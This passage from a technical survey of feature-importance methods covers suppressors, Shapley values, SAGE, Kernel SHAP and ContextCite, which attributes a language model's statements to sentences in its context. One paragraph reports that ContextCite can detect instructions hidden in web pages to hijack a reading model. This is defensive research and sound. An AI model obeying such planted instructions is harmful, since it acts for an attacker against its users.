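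A stronger signal doesn't help in the best linear classifier, because doubling the difference between the class averages doubles every weight and leaves the ratio of 1 to 2 unchanged. But one of their classifiers was a support vector machine, which further adjustment doesn't improve once every training example lies clearly on the correct side of the boundary. A strong signal can separate the examples this well without the classifier cancelling any noise, which probably explains why it helped. Suppressors are then most likely to get large weights when the signal is weak and the classifier is close to optimal, or when a few disturbances dominate the noise. Wilming and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how large the problem is in practice, and they recommend simulations that imitate the data at hand.

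### Is a suppressor important?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, hold that a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They treat this association as necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, which makes age a suppressor. A doctor who reads that age is important may conclude that older people are at greater risk, or may know that they aren't and distrust a model that is working properly.

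Verdinelli and Wasserman's requirements lead to the opposite conclusion. They want importance to be zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on the feature, and to be unaffected by correlations between features. In a linear model they want it to equal the squared weight, as their rescaled ablation drop does. In the first brain case the label equals x₁ − x₂, so the two features are equally important by this measure. Their first requirement alone rules out a score of zero for x₂, but the rule of Haufe and colleagues requires it, so no single score can satisfy both.

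Much of this conflict disappears when we distinguish two relationships between x₂ and the label. The association rule concerns their relationship across all items, ignoring other features, while the squared weight concerns their relationship among items with the same x₁. In the second brain case, x₂ has no signal of its own but is decisive in combination with x₁. An item with x₁ = 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, but if we then learn that x₂ is 0.3, which is less than one standard deviation above average, the probability of the first class rises to 98.6%.

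Both facts are about the data, but different people need each one. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who has to know where in the brain a function is located, with an engineer who builds a device that lets paralysed patients communicate. The surgeon should disregard the weight of x₂, but the engineer would lose almost six percentage points of accuracy by removing that sensor.

The association rule works poorly for features that matter only together. In the two-coin example, the coins together determine the label, but neither is associated with it alone, so under the rule neither can be important. Wilming and colleagues accept that non-linear problems need a better definition. The PatternLocal example already departs from the rule, because the method is supposed to credit x₁ and x₂ even though each alone is as unrelated to the label as x₃. Unlike x₃, they contain the signals s₁ and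 s₂, but an analyst can know that only from how the data arose.

Effects can also cancel. In the exam example from the section on opt-in models, attending a review session adds two points for everyone who goes, but attendance has no association with the result. Wilming and colleagues consider such cancellations irrelevant in practice. They may be right about exact zeros, but exact zeros are equally rare among suppressors. If feature 2 at the start of this section had a mean difference of 0.05 instead of 0, it would pass the association rule, yet its weight would still be −4.47, opposite in sign to its association with class B. The size of the association is more useful to an analyst than a test of whether one exists.

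The squared weight has the same weaknesses as weights in general. Wilming and colleagues' main criticism of methods based only on the model is that these methods treat correlated features as if each could change alone.

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Haufe and colleagues now accept that different purposes can call for different correct notions of explanation, such as when developers want to find every feature a model uses so that they can drop the rest. They still maintain that association is necessary for the usual purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering new relationships and choosing what to change. Their case is strong for expert checks, but the requirement seems too strict for discovery, because learning that blood pressure has to be read relative to age would also be a discovery.

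Neither definition is enough when the feature is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on such an attribute may be using it to predict performance or to remove its influence from another measurement. Suppose x₂ in the second brain case were the attribute. The score x₁ + 2x₂ is unrelated to x₂, but two people with the same x₁ can get different scores if their x₂ differs. If a regulator saw the weight of 2 and ordered the company to delete x₂, the new score would depend on x₁ alone and have a correlation of −0.43 with the attribute.

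## Sharing credit by testing many sets of features

In the three-feature example, adding feature 1 to an empty model raises accuracy by 19.1 points (its opt-in score). Adding it to a model that already has features 2 and 3 raises accuracy by only 0.3 points (its ablation drop). The gain is 8.4 points if the model has only feature 3, and 0.5 points if it has only feature 2. The Shapley value combines these four gains into one score by averaging over every order in which the features could be added.

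### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the predictive value v. With p features,

Shapley value of feature j = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

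Three features can be added in six orders. For each order, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each feature adds, starting from the 50% accuracy of guessing.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 19.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 4.6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 19.1 | 4.8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
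| 3, 2, 1 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The three features get almost equal scores, whereas features 1 and 2 were well ahead of feature 3 in the opt-in models and far behind it in the ablation study. Apart from rounding, the scores add up to the full classifier's 24.2-point improvement over guessing, which neither the ablation drops nor the opt-in scores did.

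Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with the following four properties. The scores add up to the total. Two features that always add the same amount get the same score. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. And if v is the sum of two other measures of value, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two measures.

The average can also credit a feature that helps only when some, but not all, of the other features are in the model. In the earlier example, where the label is Z × W plus noise and Q is a proxy for Z, Q scored zero both alone and on removal. Its Shapley value is 0.135, because it adds 0.81 when W is in the model and Z is not, which happens in one order out of six. Z gets 0.23 and W gets 0.635. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that giving credit to a proxy here is not an error, since Q does help when Z is missing.

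In the second brain case, the suppressor x₂ adds nothing to an empty model and 5.8 points to a model that already has x₁. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 2.9 points, compared with 46.0 for x₁.

### What happens to copies

Defenders of the Shapley value consider its treatment of redundant features its main advantage. Williamson and Feng, who developed statistical tests for it, point out that an ablation study gives zero to each of two identical useful features, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Iooss and Prieur similarly describe it as a way to divide a group of inputs' joint contribution among the individual inputs.

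Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that this solves the problem of correlation. They use a label that follows

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + γX₃ + … + γXₚ + noise

where every feature has a variance of 1, and ask how important X₁ is under squared error in four cases.

| Weights | Relationship between the features | Ablation drop of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ has a weight (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
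| Only X₁ has a weight (γ = 0) | Identical | 0 | β²/p |
| X₁ has no weight (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ has no weight (β = 0) | Identical | 0 | γ²(p − 1)²/p |

When the features are independent, both methods give the answer that Verdinelli and Wasserman want. When the features are identical and only X₁ has a weight, X₁'s Shapley value shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. If X₁ instead has no weight, and so isn't in the formula, its Shapley value can still be large.

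The last entry in the table differs from the one in their paper, which is γ²p², where p is the number of features. The paper's formula can't be right, because the scores have to add up to the total explained variance. If all the features are identical, the label is γ(p − 1) times their common value, plus noise, so together they explain a variance of γ²(p − 1)², and each feature's equal share is γ²(p − 1)²/p. With ten features and γ = 1, the total is 81 and each share is 8.1, but the paper's formula would give each feature 100. The correction doesn't affect their argument, since 8.1 is still far from zero.

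But identical features are a poor test of whether X₁ "really" matters, because a formula that uses only X₁ fits the data exactly as well as one that uses only the others. An equal split is a reasonable way to express this. The criticism is stronger for near-copies, because we can use the data to tell them apart. Suppose the label is X₂ plus noise, and X₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₂. X₁ alone explains 0.81 of the variance that X₂ explains, and it adds nothing once X₂ is included, so its Shapley value is about 0.41, against 0.59 for X₂. These values would mislead an analyst who wants to know which feature the label depends on, but not one who wants to know which measurements carry the signal.

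Verdinelli and Wasserman also object to the properties that define the Shapley value. They see no reason why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in poor models, which is what most sets of features make. They don't expect importance to add up when features interact. They also don't think a score of 7.2 has a clear meaning, whereas an ablation drop is the loss from deleting a feature. The objection about meaning is the most serious in practice. Anyone who adds feature 1 to a model gains 19.1, 8.4, 0.5 or 0.3 points, depending on which features the model already has, but never the average of 8.0.

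Adding a near-copy can also change the scores of unrelated features. If the file contains only features 1 and 3, their Shapley values are 13.8 and 10.1. Adding feature 2 improves accuracy by just 0.3 points but lowers feature 3's score to 8.3. This happens because accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to D². When D² is the measure of value, feature 3 scores 0.64 with or without feature 2, and features 1 and 2 score 0.53 each.

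For the same reason, a high Shapley value is an unreliable guide to which features to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide credit, cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen and treats feature selection as a separate problem. In a simple case, a signal that explains 4 units of variance appears in five identical columns, next to an independent feature that explains 1 unit. Each copy scores 0.8 and the independent feature scores 1. Keeping only the highest-scoring column would explain 1 unit, whereas keeping one of the copies would explain 4.

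An analyst can avoid averaging by choosing one suitable base set. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, suggest leaving out the features that correlate strongly with the one under study, using a cut-off of 0.5 in their examples, and then measuring the ablation drop as usual. The base for feature 1 is then feature 3 alone, and the drop is 8.4 points. Feature 3 isn't strongly correlated with any other feature, so its drop stays at 4.6 points. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the method somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends on the cut-off, but each number still comes from comparing two specific models.

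### SAGE

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and p features form 2ᵖ sets. With twenty features and one minute per model, the training would take about two years. Analysts therefore sample random orders of the features, add the features one at a time in each order, and average each feature's gain over many orders. Each order of twenty features still requires training about twenty models. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result of Williamson and Feng that the number of sampled sets should grow in proportion to the number of examples, which can mean thousands of models for a large dataset.

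SAGE, the method that Covert and colleagues propose, trains only one model and averages its predictions over the missing features. The procedure is:

1. Pick a random example and a random order of the features. Start from the model's average prediction and note its loss on the example.
2. Reveal the example's features one at a time. After each one, fill in the features that are still hidden with values from other rows, do this many times, and average the predictions.
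3. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it was revealed.
4. Repeat with new examples and orders, and average the credits. Stop when the largest standard error is small, for example 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

In principle, the filled-in values should be plausible given the revealed ones. With such values, SAGE gives exactly the same scores as retraining on every set, provided the model is the best possible one and the loss is log loss or squared error. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the values from unrelated rows, which they regard as a defect. Like shuffling, this can create impossible inputs.

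The choice also affects what the score means. As in the earlier example of body mass index, using plausible values can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, while using values from unrelated rows gives it none. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises the use of plausible values for this reason, and adds that it gives some credit to so many features that the list becomes unmanageable.

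*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) argues for retraining instead. A model can use a feature it doesn't need, so replacing that feature's values raises the loss even though a retrained model could do without it. This is a fair criticism of methods that put one replacement value into the model. It doesn't hold for a perfect model with exact averaging, where Covert and colleagues' equivalence result applies, but real models and averages are imperfect. Retraining wouldn't keep proxies' scores at zero either, since Q's score of 0.135 in the product example already assumes the best possible model for every set of features.

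Covert and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the value of whole sets of features. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand random feature sets, retrained a model on each, and compared the model's performance with the sum of its features' scores. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would mean that the sums track performance perfectly.

| Score | Bank marketing | Bike rentals | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
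|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation drop | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Opt-in score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Shuffling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The ablation drops fail on the digits because each feature is a single pixel and a retrained network can do without any one of them, so the drops are mostly noise. SAGE does well, but to two decimal places it ties with ordinary shuffling on all five datasets, and the opt-in scores are close behind. The experiment shows that single-feature ablation is a poor guide when there are many overlapping features, but it gives little reason to prefer SAGE for this purpose to methods that take less computation. No score does well on the digits, probably because the value of a set of overlapping pixels is far from the sum of the pixels' individual values.

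### A simulation that scores each method against its own target

In a simulation published in November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculated the true opt-in score, ablation drop and Shapley value of every feature, and judged each importance method only against the quantity it estimates. Many comparisons instead mark a method down for not measuring something it wasn't meant to measure.

They used 48 scenarios, which combined two sample sizes (200 and 1,000), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three levels of correlation (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four formulas for the label. Each scenario had 50 repetitions. Some features came in redundant pairs, which entered the formula through their average. Others were proxies, correlated with a feature in the formula but absent from it, and 60% had no connection to the label at all. In the linear formula with ten features and a correlation of 0.9, the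 true values are:

| Feature | Opt-in score | Ablation drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of the redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| The feature with a proxy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Each of the six unrelated features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns are correct. Only the ablation drop gives the proxy a zero, and only the Shapley values add up to the total explained variance of 1.95.

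The analysts then used six learning methods to estimate these values. Two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, are networks that predict from labelled rows without fitting parameters to the task. Three were versions of boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the sixth was the elastic net, a linear model. The next table shows, for a formula with curved effects, the share of features with truly positive importance that each method placed at the top of its ranking. The analysts gave each method the number of such features.

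| Learning method | Opt-in models | Ablation | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Boosted trees (three versions) | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Elastic net | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The elastic net does badly in every column because it is a linear model and can't fit the curves, and no way of scoring features can make up for that. On the linear formula, it did as well as any other method. The flexible methods differ little, except for opt-in models.

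That exception may come from the procedure. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the boosted trees' settings once, using all the features, and reused them for every smaller model. A model with one feature then got as many trees as a model with fifty, and it could overfit. The effect was extreme for a formula made only of products of features, where every true opt-in score is zero. The absolute values of the boosted trees' estimated scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the label's variance, compared with 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2, which have no such settings to reuse. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that choosing new settings for each model could change these results. SAGE avoids the problem because it doesn't retrain, and the boosted trees did about as well as the networks with SAGE.

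The SAGE results also have limits. The calculation took so much computing that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran it only with ten features. They also drew the missing values from the true distribution of the features, which nobody knows for real data. All the labels were numbers instead of classes.

### A recommender with two overlapping inputs

*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a system for recommending AI models, shows how the Shapley value can correct an ablation study. Its network learned from 1.62 million published test results to predict which of about 47,000 published models would do best on a given dataset, without running any of them. The inputs included an identifier, a name and a text description for each model, and an identifier and a description for each dataset.

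Removing either the model's name or its description alone understated how much the system used them. The Shapley values showed that each contributes substantially by itself but adds much less when the other is present. This overlap makes sense because a name such as "LLaMA-3.1-70B" already gives the model's family and size, which a description is likely to repeat. Someone who saw only the results of removing one input at a time might have dropped both.

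The diagnosis requires both sets of results because a Shapley value alone doesn't show whether a feature's credit comes from being one of several substitutes or from being part of a combination. Cai and colleagues could make the comparison because five groups of inputs form only 32 sets.

### Weights fitted to random deletions

Shapley values are also the weights of a linear model. Imagine a table with a row for every set of features and a column for every feature, containing 1 if the set includes the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The label of each row is v(S). Covert and colleagues note that the Shapley values are the weights that minimise

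Σ weight(S) × [v(S) − sum of the scores of the features in S]²

where

weight(S) = (p − 1) / [number of sets of that size × |S| × (p − |S|)]

The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, so the scores have to match the values of those two sets exactly. They only approximate the values of the other sets. In the three-feature example, the scores of features 1 and 2 add up to 15.9 points, but the pair is worth 19.6.

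The same idea can explain a single prediction. An analyst takes one email, deletes a random selection of its words, and records the spam filter's output. After repeating this many times, the analyst fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words remained. This model gives each word a weight, even if the filter is a neural network that has no single weight for each word.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin popularized this approach in 2016 with LIME, which gives more influence to altered copies that stay close to the original and keeps only a few non-zero weights. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that replacing LIME's weighting with the formula above gives Shapley values for the prediction. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives the most influence to sets that keep very few or nearly all of the features. With twenty words, a set that keeps or deletes only one word counts nearly 50,000 times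 as much as a set that keeps ten, although there are far more sets of ten.

Correlation doesn't shift these weights the way it shifts an ordinary classifier's, because the analyst can toss a coin for each deletion, which makes the columns independent apart from chance. With enough deletions, a word's weight is the average output when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its context

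Language models often answer questions from documents in their context, the text supplied along with the question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used random deletions to find out which sentences led to a particular statement in an answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete each sentence of the context with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate how probable the model's original statement is with the shortened context, and convert the probability to log-odds.
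3. Repeat with new random deletions.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remained. The weights are the scores.

The lasso needs fewer runs than an ordinary linear fit, which needs at least 99 to determine the weights for 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most weights can be zero. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences out of 98 that mattered. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model requires.

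They tested ContextCite on the small language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions from a Wikipedia article, answering questions that need several documents, and summarising news. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the model was to generate the statement. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With only 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, including deleting each sentence separately, which takes one run per sentence. The model's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each part of the text, did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

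A high score means that a sentence led the model to its statement, not that the sentence supports it. A sentence the model misreads should still get a high score, and no sentence should get one if the model answers from what it learned in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used these scores to check answers by giving Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asking whether its own statement followed from them. Its judgements separated right answers from wrong ones much better than when it saw the whole context. The model's answers also improved when it answered again from the top-scoring sentences.

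The scores can also reveal an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page to take over a model that reads it. In tests of handwritten and computer-optimised attacks, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But a planted instruction that changes the whole answer is easy to find, since few other sentences have such a large effect.

### Where a linear summary fails

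Random deletions make the columns independent, but the parts of a text can still interact. For example, two sentences might state the same fact, so that the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one of them remains and 0 if neither does. Another question might need two different facts, so that the log-odds are 4 only if both sentences remain. The table shows the true log-odds and the predictions of the best linear summary when all combinations are equally common.

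| Sentences kept | Either is enough: true | Linear summary | Both are needed: true | Linear summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| One | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each sentence has a weight of 2 and a Shapley value of 2, whether either sentence is enough on its own or both are needed. Testing each sentence alone, and then removing each from the full set, separates the two situations. When either is enough, each sentence scores 4 alone and 0 on removal, so deleting one doesn't change the answer. When both are needed, each scores 0 alone and 4 on removal, so deleting one destroys the answer.

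Cohen-Wang and colleagues' checks might not expose this. They test predicted effects on random deletions like those used to produce the weights, and in the example the linear summary ranks such deletions in roughly the right order. But it mispredicts the effect of deleting a single sentence, which is often the change a reader has in mind.

A more complete summary adds terms for combinations. Let s₁ be 1 if the first sentence remains and −1 if it doesn't, and define s₂ in the same way. Then

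either is enough: log-odds = 3 + s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂

both are needed: log-odds = 1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂

The coefficient of the product is negative for substitutes and positive for partners. Any function that depends only on which parts remain has an exact formula of this kind, called its Fourier expansion. Its length is a problem because 1,000 parts give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms.

*SPEX* (2025) relies on only a few of these terms being large, and adapts a signal-processing algorithm to find them without calculating the rest. It uses this expansion partly because small errors in the recorded outputs stay small in the coefficients, whereas they can grow in formulas that use 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up meant to require fewer runs of the model, describes SPEX as the first robust method to find interactions among about 1,000 parts.

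For a few high-scoring sentences, an analyst can find the product term for each pair without a special algorithm by running the model four times: with both sentences, with each one alone, and with neither. The result is exact for that pair as long as the rest of the context stays the same.
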